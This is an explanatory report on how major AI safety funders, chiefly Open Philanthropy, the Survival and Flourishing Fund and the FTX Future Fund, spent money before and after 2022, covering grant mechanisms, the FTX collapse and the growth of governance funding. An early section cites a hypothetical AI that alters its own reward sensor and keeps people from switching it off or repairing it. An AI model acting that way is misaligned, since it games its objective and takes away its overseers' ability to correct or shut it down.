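# How the main AI safety funders widened their priorities beyond technical misalignment after 2022

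## Who funded AI safety before the end of 2022, and what they paid for

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including global catastrophes. The companies that build AI do some of this work, and governments have taken on more of it since 2023. Gifts from a very small number of wealthy donors paid for the growth of the field's independent research groups, policy institutes and training programs. The largest of these funders is Coefficient Giving, a San Francisco organization that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

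Before 2023, much of the research these donors paid for was about how to stop AI systems from pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Since then, they and several new donors have also funded work on AI law and policy, the security of AI companies, the welfare of AI systems, public reasoning, and protection against small groups using AI to seize power. Spending on research into unintended goals also grew over the same years.

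### The problem the donors started from

Technical misalignment, the original problem, occurs when an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The proposed remedy is research on the system itself. The problem often arises because the objective people write down differs from what they want. Holden Karnofsky gave a simple example in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016). A reinforcement learning system learns to behave in whatever way earns it the most of a numerical reward. The AI company DeepMind had built one that played many Atari games very well, with the score as its reward. A much more capable system outside a video game might find a formally correct solution that nobody wanted, such as altering its own reward sensor to always report the maximum and then keeping anyone from switching it off or repairing it.

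Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, classed such cases as "accident risks". He thought testing might miss them, because a harmful strategy can look like a clever one and because some behavior might emerge only in complicated real situations. He also thought institutions racing to deploy their systems might skip precautions. A year later, Daniel Dewey (2017), Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI, used the now-standard word "misalignment" in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. He distinguished misalignment risks, which concern whether AI systems will reliably do what people want, from strategic risks, which concern how powerful actors will respond to advanced AI.

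Karnofsky saw reason to fund this work even though AI could do little in 2016, because he put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines the term as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Few people with a background in machine learning were working on the dangers, and he knew of only one other private funder on a similar scale, Elon Musk. His main doubt had been whether early research could help, since future AI might look nothing like the AI of 2016. He gave up much of that doubt after conversations with researchers identified problems they could start on at once, such as getting a system to learn people's values from their behavior, or to notice when its inputs no longer resemble its training data.

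Some grantees, above all the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, held that misalignment was the central danger. Open Philanthropy, the largest donor, was less committed to that view. Karnofsky's rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, but likely enough to matter given the stakes. He was also concerned about misuse, in which authoritarians or terrorists use AI to build some enormously powerful technology, and he did not rank either risk above the other. He ranked economic change through automation lower because he expected it to develop gradually, do less extreme damage and attract more attention from others. Misalignment therefore probably owed its early prominence at Open Philanthropy more to a list of technical problems that a donor could pay someone to work on than to a firm belief that it outranked every other risk.

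### The funders as they stood in 2022

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Karnofsky (2012) reported in *GiveWell and Good Ventures* that the couple aimed to give away most of their net worth. AI was one of the organization's many programs, which also included global health, farm animal welfare, scientific research and pandemic preparedness.

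Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, donated through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which runs grant rounds about twice a year. The fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists the crypto entrepreneur Jed McCaleb and the Casey and Family Foundation as donors alongside Tallinn in the second half of 2021. In both 2022 rounds, Tallinn was the only donor.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns and makes grants, ran the field's first large grant competition in 2015. Musk supplied most of the money for the three-year program, and Open Philanthropy co-funded its call for applications. In early 2023 the institute joined Tallinn as a second donor, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023).

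The Long-Term Future Fund made relatively small grants. It is part of EA Funds, a set of pooled donation funds connected to effective altruism. That movement uses evidence and argument to try to find which donations and careers do the most good. Many of the fund's grants went to individuals, for instance to someone who wanted a few months to study before attempting technical safety research.

The Future Fund, part of the charitable foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched in February 2022. It planned to give at least $100 million that year and said it could in principle give up to $1 billion. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, of which roughly $20 million, or 15%, went to AI. The rest went to other areas, including pandemics, effective altruism itself, economic growth and "epistemic institutions". The fund ended when FTX collapsed in November.

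The field was less varied than a list of five funders suggests. The Future Fund's head, Nick Beckstead, had earlier investigated AI grants for Open Philanthropy. When a reader asked under the launch post of the Future Fund (2022) what the new fund would add, Beckstead replied that its background worldview was "very similar" to Open Philanthropy's.

### How the money reaches a project

Donors seldom choose the projects themselves. Open Philanthropy's staff looked for candidates, investigated them and recommended grants, and a separate legal entity paid. In most cases, according to Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page, the payer was a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, an account at a public charity whose donors suggest where the money should go. Most of the money in the fund came from Tuna and Moskovitz. Some recommendations went to Good Ventures instead. An investigation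 usually has five stages, according to Coefficient Giving's current *Grantmaking Process*. It begins with a conversation with the possible grantee and a short note to senior staff, and the investigator does in-depth research only if senior staff agree.

The Future Fund tried to involve more people in that judgment. It gave budgets to part-time outsiders, called "regrantors", who could recommend grants. It began with 21 regrantors, most of whom had between $250,000 and a few million dollars to spend in about six months. The fund checked each proposed grant for possible harms and conflicts of interest, then paid it. The fund reasoned that large funders overlook good projects that people closer to the work would know about.

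Projects can also apply in response to a request for proposals, a public call in which a funder states which subjects are eligible. Whoever writes that list therefore has a large say in what counts as safety work. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition worked this way. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's calls are looser. Its *SFF-2022-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2022), for the second half of 2022, gave an estimated budget of $8 million and described what its largest donor was more interested in funding. Early applicants could also ask for a "speculation grant", an advance of up to $200,000 from each "speculator" who approved it, before the main round finished.

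### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses its own method, the S-process (the S stands for "simulation"), to allocate grants in its main rounds. Five or six evaluators, whom the fund calls recommenders, read the applications and state how much good each applicant could do with another dollar, given how much it already has. A program then has the evaluators take turns spending, and on each turn the money goes to the applicant that evaluator thinks would do the most good with the next dollar.

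In an invented example, Anna and Ben can each allocate $200,000 among three applicants in steps of $100,000, and they score the value of each step from 0 to 10.

| Applicant | Anna, first $100,000 | Anna, next $100,000 | Ben, first $100,000 | Ben, next $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment lab | 10 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Policy group | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Voting-reform charity | 0 | 0 | 9 | 6 |

Anna goes first and funds the lab, a grant she values at 10. Ben funds the voting-reform charity, which he values at 9. On Anna's second turn, the lab already has $100,000, so she values another grant to it at 6. She values a first grant to the policy group at 5, so she funds the lab again. Ben also values a second grant to his charity at 6 and a first grant to the policy group at 5, so he funds the charity again. The lab and the charity end up with $200,000 each, and the policy group gets nothing,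 even though both evaluators rather liked it.

Averaging the scores would have split the same $400,000 differently. The four highest averages were for the lab's first step (6), the policy group's first (5), the charity's first (4.5) and the policy group's second (4), so the policy group would have received $200,000, and the lab and the charity $100,000 each.

The real program allocates money in much smaller steps, which were $1,000 each in 2021. It counts the money a project receives from every evaluator, so if Ben had also rated the lab highly, Anna's first grant would have left him freer to spend elsewhere. Between runs, the evaluators meet, argue and revise their numbers. The donor decides how far to defer to each evaluator and adjusts the final amounts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund acknowledges that the system favors projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, and that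 the results do not represent the group's average opinion. This helps explain why Tallinn's grants ranged so widely, since an unusual project needed only one enthusiastic evaluator.

### What the money bought

The best-known early grant went to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research lab. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million, split evenly over three years. Good Ventures lists the grant on the same terms. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member were to oversee its safety and governance work.

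Open Philanthropy filed the grant under AI risk, and in effect it bought a seat in the governance of an AI company. This was unusual for a safety grant. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that OpenAI was then working mostly on making AI more capable, and justified the grant mainly as a way to form a partnership. It argued that if transformative AI came soon, OpenAI would have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

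In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended the next very large grant, $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency. Open Philanthropy explained on its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* page that it expected governments to face growing demands to act on AI and to need good advice. It also thought security officials too often equated technological superiority with safety, when a race for superiority could make accidents more likely.

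Open Philanthropy also worried that heavy government involvement in AI, "and especially regulation", might come too early and do harm, and that the new center could help bring it about. This reservation reads oddly after the years of AI legislation that followed. Open Philanthropy made the grant anyway, then gave the center another $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August, the latter recorded in Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. The three grants total about $102 million, more than three times the OpenAI grant.

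Technical research received steady funding in smaller grants. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years, made in October 2017. Redwood Research, a technical safety lab founded in 2021, received $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy that year and $10.7 million the next. Technical groups also received the largest grants in both of Tallinn's 2022 rounds. Redwood received $1.27 million in the first half of the year, and the Alignment Research Center, Christiano's organization, received $2.18 million in the second half, more than a fifth of that round's roughly $9.5 million.

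Below the largest grants, the lists were very mixed. In the first half of 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) recommended a total of $1.15 million for three forecasting projects, nearly as much as for Redwood. These were the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, the Social Science Prediction Platform and the prediction market Manifold Markets. The fund also recommended $381,000 for the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance and $50,000 for the Sentience Institute, which studies whose interests count morally, including those of possible digital minds. The second list, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022), included $437,000 for the Center for Election Science, $196,000 for the Constructive Dialogue Institute and $1 million for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong. The Lightcone grant was for field-building,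 which means funding training, events and meeting places that bring people into a field and keep them there.

Open Philanthropy had planned to fund a mixture of work from the start. An early version of its program page, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, listed strategic and policy work alongside technical research on accidents. Nearly every subject that gained money after 2022 therefore had some forerunner on these lists, and what changed later was the scale and scope of the funding. Some subjects had more room to grow than others. AI policy already had one institution with about $100 million in funding, but most of the other policy groups on Tallinn's lists were operating on a few hundred thousand dollars or less. In the second half of 2022, the Legal Priorities Project received $115,000 and The Future Society received $84,000.

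## The collapse of the FTX Future Fund and what replaced it, 2022 to 2024

The Future Fund made grants for less than nine months, from the end of February to November 2022. Most of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, and the rest from three of his business associates. It gave AI safety groups a large source of money that did not depend on Moskovitz, Tuna or Tallinn.

### What the fund wanted to pay for

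At its launch, the FTX Future Fund (2022) listed among its interests safe AI development, catastrophic biological risks, better institutions, economic growth, relations between great powers and effective altruism. One reader called economic growth an unusual choice, since effective altruists concerned with the far future generally preferred to work on specific risks. The fund replied that it had "a more robust interest" in neglected existential risks such as AI, and that its team disagreed about the order of priority.

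In its June 2022 update, the FTX Future Fund sorted its first 262 grants and investments under ten headings and "other".

| Area | Grants | Total | Part chosen by regrantors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 76 | $20M | $11M |
| Effective altruism | 61 | $34M | $7M |
| Biorisk and recovery from catastrophe | 30 | $30M | $1M |
| Epistemic institutions | 21 | $8M | $4M |
| Empowering exceptional people | 18 | $10M | $3M |
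| Other | 17 | $16M | under $1M |
| Values and reflective processes | 13 | $3M | $1M |
| Economic growth | 9 | $7M | $5M |
| Space governance | 7 | under $1M | under $1M |
| Great power relations | 6 | $2M | under $1M |
| Research that can help the fund improve | 4 | $1M | under $1M |

"Epistemic institutions" are organizations and tools that help people form accurate beliefs. The fund's grants in this area included $2 million to launch the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting and $500,000 for Public Editor, a project to label misinformation and reasoning errors in news articles.

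Outside regrantors chose 60 of the 76 AI grants, and another 15 came through a public call for applications. The remaining one, worth roughly $4 million, was among the 25 grants and investments that staff found themselves, which totaled about $73 million. Most of the fund's AI spending therefore originated outside its staff. The fund estimated that about 80% of the regranted money went to projects it would probably have been happy to support without deferring to the regrantor. This suggests that the regrantors' judgment was similar to the staff's, and that their main contribution was to find projects the staff had not heard of.

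The largest AI grant among the fund's examples was $5 million to Ought, which was building Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model. The fund hoped the project would teach people to supervise the steps of an AI system's reasoning as well as its final answer. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, received $1.5 million for alignment theory. AI Impacts, a research group, received up to $250,000 to repeat a survey of machine learning experts about future AI. Many of the other grants were very small, including more than 20 of $3,000 to $20,000 for students' summer research, mostly in AI safety.

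Estimates of how much the fund gave to AI safety vary. One count of named grants from February to August 2022 comes to $18.7 million, with an estimated total of about $32 million. The fund's own figure for AI had already reached $20 million by mid-June, probably because the fund had not published every grant and counted some policy work under AI.

### The collapse and the recovery of money already paid

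The fund's team, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, resigned on November 10 in an open letter (Fortune, 2022). They wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that had financed the fund. They thought many committed grants would probably go unpaid.

Some grantees had already hired people or turned down other jobs because they had been promised funding. Others had received their money but did not know whether they could keep it. When a company goes bankrupt in the United States, the people winding it up can try to recover payments it made earlier, including gifts, so that creditors get more back. Grantees call this a clawback.

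The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, became the field's most visible case. In October 2023, FTX's lawyers asked the bankruptcy court for permission to subpoena the center about payments totaling at least $6.5 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The center received the money between May and September 2022, according to crypto.news' *FTX probes $6.5m payments to Center for AI Safety*, which drew on the same filing. FTX alleged that the center had not responded to requests for a voluntary accounting, though the two sides had spoken by phone in August and exchanged emails in October.

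By 2024 the lawyers had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits of all kinds without suing any of them. That figure comes from a court-appointed examiner. In *FTX Examiner Report*, Molly shared the examiner's findings with affected charities, along with a note from Open Philanthropy's legal team. FTX had made more than 1,200 charitable donations. The lawyers pursued the largest first and judged that the smallest would cost more to recover than they were worth, but Molly knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received clawback letters.

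### Open Philanthropy raises its bar

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but it paused most new commitments in its "longtermist" programs, which aimed to improve the long-run future and covered AI risk, pandemics, and the growth of the effective altruism community. In Open Philanthropy's November statement, Karnofsky gave three reasons: many more projects would now be asking for money; Open Philanthropy's own capital had shrunk over the past year, partly because Meta's share price had fallen; and the field was growing anyway. He still expected Open Philanthropy to spend billions of dollars on these programs over the coming decades.

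His staff then had to decide which projects to turn down. They ranked nearly all the longtermist grants they had made in the previous 18 months, and some made by FTX-backed funders. For any two grants, they asked which they would keep if they could make only one. They sorted the ranked list into tiers and calculated the cost of funding everything down to each tier. To set a budget, they estimated how much they could spend each year if they used up the available capital over a given period. At a 5% real return, spending about 8% of the starting capital each year exhausts it in 20 years, and spending about 5.5% exhausts it in 50.

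About 40% of the past grants, measured in dollars, fell in the tiers that Open Philanthropy would now fund without further conditions. Including the next tier, which it would fund only in some circumstances, raised the share to about 70%. In January 2023 Open Philanthropy gave 55% as a reasonable single estimate of the share that met the new bar. Karnofsky stressed that the rest had not been bad grants, and he expected total longtermist spending to stay flat or rise. The new bar therefore made each project compete with more others for funding, but did not shrink the AI budget.

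Readers disagreed about whether this was the right response. Some argued that Open Philanthropy should spend more for a year or so, because the stranded projects still had their people and ideas and lacked only money, so an extra dollar should do an unusual amount of good. Others replied that FTX's approval had never proved a project worthwhile, and preferred grants of about three months to help people move on to something else. Open Philanthropy recommended $753,162 in career transition grants for individuals who had lost Future Fund money, and supported some affected organizations separately.

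Open Philanthropy's call for applications from stranded grantees, however, covered only work in its three longtermist areas. It promised to judge them by the same standard as other applicants, with some allowance for the value of stability. A forecasting group could still apply if it could present its work as part of one of those areas, but a project on economic growth or space governance had much less chance. Open Philanthropy never announced that it was abandoning the Future Fund's other interests, most of which it had not taken up as longtermist programs.

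### The funds that started in 2023

Lightspeed Grants opened in June 2023 with a budget of $5 million. Lightcone Infrastructure ran it, and Tallinn supplied most of the money. Its founder, Oliver Habryka, had spent years evaluating grants for the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and thought both treated applicants badly because their forms were too long and their answers took months. Donors also waited to see whether somebody else would pay first, which he called "donor-chicken". Lightspeed Grants promised an application that took one or two hours and a reply within 60 days, or 14 for urgent cases.

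About five evaluators used a variant of the S-process. If four of them each wanted to give the same group $1,000, the program charged each $250 and returned the other $750 to spend on their next choices. It repeated this until almost nothing was left to return.

Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million, nearly twice its budget. At Tallinn's request, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) announced these grants together with its own for the second half of the year, for a combined $21.29 million. The two programs had separate evaluators, and Lightspeed settled its amounts first so that the other group could avoid funding the same thing twice. Of the combined total, $9.16 million came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's own process, and the remaining $2.51 million consisted of advances to applicants and a grant Tallinn made on his own to a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

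The Survival and Flourishing Fund had already doubled its planned $10 million in the first half of 2023. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists about $18 million for the two 2022 rounds and about $42 million for the two 2023 rounds, including Lightspeed. The $24 million increase is not far below the estimated $32 million that the Future Fund gave to AI safety, although some of the increase went to biosecurity and other causes. By this rough measure, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute replaced much of the lost AI money within about a year.

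Manifund copied the Future Fund's regranting more directly. It grew out of Manifold Markets, a prediction market company that had received a $1 million investment from the Future Fund. In mid-2023 Manifund gave 14 regrantors budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 each, and one anonymous donor provided $1.5 million of the money. Unlike the Future Fund, it published every grant with the regrantor's reasons. It also decided not to pay regrantors at first, partly because its co-founder Austin Chen suspected that the Future Fund's payments had created "bad incentives + optics". Manifund allocated only $2 million across all its programs in 2023, while the Future Fund had set aside more than $100 million for its regrantors, who had used about $31 million of it by mid-June 2022.

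JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2023. It pools money from several donors to fill urgent gaps. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), it has made more than 150 grants since September 2023 with the equivalent of about one full-time employee. It has no open application and does not itemize most of its grants publicly, so it is hard to tell how broad its priorities are.

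AI companies also contributed through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which set up an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million in October 2023. The fund distributed most of this money in 2024 and 2025, announced its latest grantees in December 2025 and now appears to be winding down.

The collapse probably does not fully explain all four. In its launch announcement, Lightspeed gave its reasons as speed, more control for donors, and a "recent uptick in interest" in existential risks from AI, and did not mention FTX. Manifund named the Future Fund as its model, but it also wanted to spread decisions more widely, and repeated that aim in an application to Open Philanthropy published on the blog *Measure is unceasing* (2023). Austin Chen wrote in another application that effective altruism funding was "overly" centralized. The collapse made that complaint more pressing, but the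 surge of public interest in AI in early 2023 would probably have brought in new donors anyway.

### Whether the range of funded work narrowed

The Future Fund's collapse probably narrowed the range of subjects that received funding in the first year or so. Most of the fund's money had gone to subjects other than AI, and no new fund took on its full list of priorities. Manifund's 2023 money went mainly to AI safety and effective altruism. Forecasting, economic growth and the study of values lost a donor that had named them as priorities in their own right.

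The new evaluators funded some AI safety work that a more cautious donor might have turned down. The combined list of late 2023 includes $404,200 for AI safety litigation, $88,900 for a movement seeking a moratorium on AI and $20,000 for the campaign group PauseAI, all through Lightspeed. That October, a Manifund regrantor gave Rob Long $7,200 for five weeks of research on AI consciousness, when Long was considering applying for jobs instead. Long founded the AI welfare organization Eleos AI a year later, and Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) quotes Long calling the grant "absolutely clutch". These grants were small, but they suggest that letting more people approve grants widened the range of funded work as much as a long list of official interests did.

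The independence that FTX's money had offered grantees was harder to replace. In the discussion under the Future Fund's resignation letter, someone from Lightcone said the organization had taken the money, despite considering Bankman-Fried untrustworthy, partly because it would come with more freedom to pursue Lightcone's own aims. Good Ventures' *Lightcone Infrastructure* (2023) records that Open Philanthropy recommended another $2.96 million for Lightcone in October 2023. Most of it was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and $370,000 was an "exit grant" for everything else Lightcone did. Lightcone could still turn to Tallinn, who gave it $410,000 that autumn, but an organization without a second donor would have had to shrink to the work Open Philanthropy wanted to fund.

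Open Philanthropy did not publish the tiers in its ranking, and grantees did not learn where they stood, which made this dependence harder to manage. One commenter involved with Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, wrote that uncertainty about the funding bar made the organization more hesitant to launch projects that would need Open Philanthropy's money. A commenter from MIRI, however, pointed out that MIRI had often criticized Open Philanthropy, its largest funder ever, and the commenter did not think this had hurt MIRI's chances of further support.

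The collapse also made a donor's reputation a practical problem for its grantees, who now faced lawyers' letters and questions about what they had known. The same Lightcone commenter had found another lender for a property purchase, to avoid a long entanglement with FTX. The remaining donors presumably became more careful too, but when Open Philanthropy twice explained its higher bar, it gave money and the number of competing projects as reasons, not reputation. The danger of relying on one foundation became plainer in 2024, when Good Ventures withdrew from several causes and grantees in those causes had no second FTX-sized donor to approach.

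## Money for AI governance and policy after ChatGPT, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Over the next year, Senate hearings, a presidential order and an international summit addressed the dangers of advanced AI. The remaining donors had funded AI governance for years, which covers the laws, standards, institutions and company policies that shape how people build and use AI, and research on them. But before ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy had admitted that it often could not tell which policies would help.

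### Why 2023 looked like an opening

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing the most capable AI models. Two weeks later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Many of the world's leading AI researchers signed it. President Biden issued a wide-ranging executive order on AI in October, and in November the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Late in the year, a bipartisan group of four senators held nine "AI Insight Forums", according to the Manhattan Institute's *A Playbook for AI Policy*.

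Open Philanthropy had funded some of the people behind these events. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2024), named the Center for AI Safety as a grantee in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, and wrote that other grantees had contributed to the summit, the executive order and a first meeting of American and Chinese scientists on AI risk. He thought policymakers would have acted more slowly without the earlier grants, which is plausible but hard to check.

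Berger also explained how the events of 2023 affected the case for spending more. Open Philanthropy chooses causes that are important, neglected by others and possible to make progress on. Although AI risk was now getting far more public attention, Berger still saw little other philanthropic money going into it. New legislation, high-level meetings and government AI safety institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan made progress look more achievable. The rapid advances in AI had also persuaded him that the technology would change the world more than he had expected.

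### What Open Philanthropy's staff wrote about policy

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's governance grantmaking, had explained its earlier caution in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, written around the end of 2020. He did not know whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce the risk of catastrophe or increase it by shifting AI development to countries with lower safety standards. He called this "sign uncertainty", meaning that a funder cannot tell whether achieving a goal would do good or harm.

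Uncertainty about whether a grant will do good or harm can make it much less attractive. In Muehlhauser's example, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing, so it produces 40 units on average, at $25,000 each. If the 60% is instead split evenly between producing nothing and doing 100 units of harm, the average falls to 10 units, at $100,000 each.

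Open Philanthropy favored research into which policy goals were worth pursuing, along with training and advice for governments. It paid the think tank Rethink Priorities $612,185 for governance research that Open Philanthropy hoped would inform its own strategy. Muehlhauser wrote that he had no concrete list of policy goals because his expectations about their effects were still changing too much.

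In April 2023, Muehlhauser published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, writing that many people had asked him for ideas since the recent advances in AI. Several of his proposals relied on controlling computing hardware, known as compute governance. Training a leading model takes a very large number of advanced chips in one place, so a government that tracks the chips can find out who is able to do it. Muehlhauser suggested tracking the most advanced chips, requiring a license to assemble large clusters of them, and requiring another license to develop the most capable models. Without tracking, a developer could avoid the other rules by using undeclared chips. He also suggested building security features into the chips to help inspectors verify compliance, and giving large clusters a power switch that works without a network connection.

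He also wanted to require developers to protect their models from theft, let an independent auditor test them, and report accidents and near misses, as airlines do. The law would clarify when developers were liable for harm, and antitrust law would let competing companies cooperate on safety. His remaining ideas were export controls on the most capable models and government funding for some kinds of alignment research and for defensive information security.

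Muehlhauser stressed that these were his personal opinions and that any of them might prove harmful. He thought the United States generally regulated too much, but made an exception for AI because many experts in the field thought it might cause human extinction. He also disclosed that he was an unpaid board member of the AI company Anthropic. He left subsidies for chip factories off the list because they might speed up AI, though he had weakly supported them a year earlier. He also left out new global institutions because he had not seen a proposal that looked both feasible and effective. *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, soon brought the list to a wider audience.

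Karnofsky was meanwhile moving from grantmaking into policy work. In *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* (2023), he announced that he would spend at least three months on AI safety standards, starting in March. Under these standards, companies would commit not to build or release a system if systematic tests showed it was too risky. Companies would police themselves at first, and governments might enforce the standards later. Karnofsky thought transformative AI could arrive within the decade, though he did not put the chance above 50%.

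In July 2023, Holden Karnofsky gave up his post as co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy to become Director of AI Strategy and work only on AI, as he explained in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy* (2023). He left in April 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. He planned to study which AI capabilities could make a catastrophe more likely and how to detect them early, according to Berger's *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* (2024). Open Philanthropy had already given Carnegie $597,717 for research on international AI governance in March 2022, according to the *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* page on Longterm Wiki, a website that collects grant records.

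### What the governance grants bought

Grants to two research organizations illustrate the growth in funding. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), founded around 2016, does research and trains people who want to enter the field. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a think tank that works on AI standards, compute governance and international agreements. Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI* and *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* record two of the grants in the table, and Longterm Wiki's *GovAI* records another.

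| Date | Recipient | Amount | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | GovAI | $2.54M over two years | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2023 | GovAI | $3.00M | Good Ventures |
| January 2024 | IAPS | $3.01M | Good Ventures |
| April 2024 | IAPS | $0.83M | Good Ventures |
| 2024, probably October | GovAI | $2.50M | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2024 | GovAI | $1.00M in two grants | Open Philanthropy |
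| February 2025 | GovAI | $3.00M in two grants | Longterm Wiki |
| April 2025 | IAPS | $11.51M over two years | Good Ventures |

The grant IAPS received in April 2025 was three times as large as its two 2024 grants combined. GovAI received about $9.5 million between May 2023 and February 2025, though some of that was for several years of work.

GovAI studied much more than technical misalignment. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists work on how outsiders could check whether AI companies keep their safety commitments, how AI affects jobs, and whether data centers cost less to build in the United Arab Emirates than in the United States. In one report, Luca Righetti estimated that if AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and plan an attack with it, the yearly chance of a lone attacker starting an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1%. The experts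 and forecasters who reviewed the estimate considered it very uncertain.

Part of the money went to people who would work in or near government. GovAI trained a record 74 fellows in 2025, in three-month programs in Washington and London. Alumni of its programs went on to work in the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute. The Horizon Institute for Public Service placed fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy paid some of their salaries, which soon drew criticism in the press.

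Other grants supported international work and advocacy. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, an earlier grantee of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, received $1.46 million over two years. The Safe AI Forum received $1.17 million for its policy work, according to Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses*. Global Shield, which advocates for policies to reduce global catastrophic risks, received $2.32 million over two years. Open Philanthropy also recommended $3 million for the Center for Responsible Innovation, whose work includes promoting AI issues and developing policy, and $636,000 for papers, roundtables and briefings at the Tony Blair Institute.

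### The 2024 request for proposals

In July 2024 Open Philanthropy opened its first public call for governance projects. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* gave six eligible subject areas.

| Subject area | Examples of the work |
|---|---|
| Technical AI governance | Compute governance, tests of models, security standards for developers |
| Policy development | Working out government policies in enough detail for lawmakers to debate and carry out |
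| Frontier company policy | Incident reporting, outside audits, and promises to take set precautions if a model shows a dangerous ability |
| International AI governance | Ways for the most important states to cooperate |
| Law | Liability, antitrust and the drafting of AI legislation |
| Strategic analysis and threat modeling | Forecasts of AI progress and studies of how a catastrophe might happen |

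Much of Muehlhauser's 2023 list reappeared here as research topics. He had set aside international governance for lack of a good proposal, but it was now a separate topic, so applicants could try to develop such a proposal.

Open Philanthropy listed only two kinds of work as ineligible: governance work without major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI, and projects that fit one of its other AI calls better. It would therefore probably have rejected even a good study of bias in hiring software. But it took a broad view of catastrophic risks, naming misaligned AI systems that kill or permanently disempower humanity, AI that helps make weapons of mass destruction, and technological change fast enough to destabilize institutions and the balance of power. An applicant could work on weapons or political upheaval without accepting the argument about misalignment.

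Applicants could request money for a research project, a training program, general support of an existing organization, or other work, such as a conference or a database of AI incidents. Open Philanthropy set a higher standard for general support because the recipient could spend it freely. It usually started with grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years and considered a larger grant if the work went well. It suggested that smaller projects apply first to other funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund.

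A first application was supposed to take no more than an hour, and Open Philanthropy aimed to answer within three weeks. Applicants could let Open Philanthropy share their proposals with more than 20 other donors. It expected those donors to give over $50 million to such work in 2024, but they turned down most of its recommendations. Open Philanthropy estimated that all philanthropy motivated by catastrophic AI risk came to less than $200 million a year, compared with about $10 billion for climate change in 2022.

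Open Philanthropy soon received more applications than it had staff to investigate. On October 16, 2024, it announced that it would keep its call for proposals open but invite fewer applicants to continue, and would reject some proposals it would previously have pursued.

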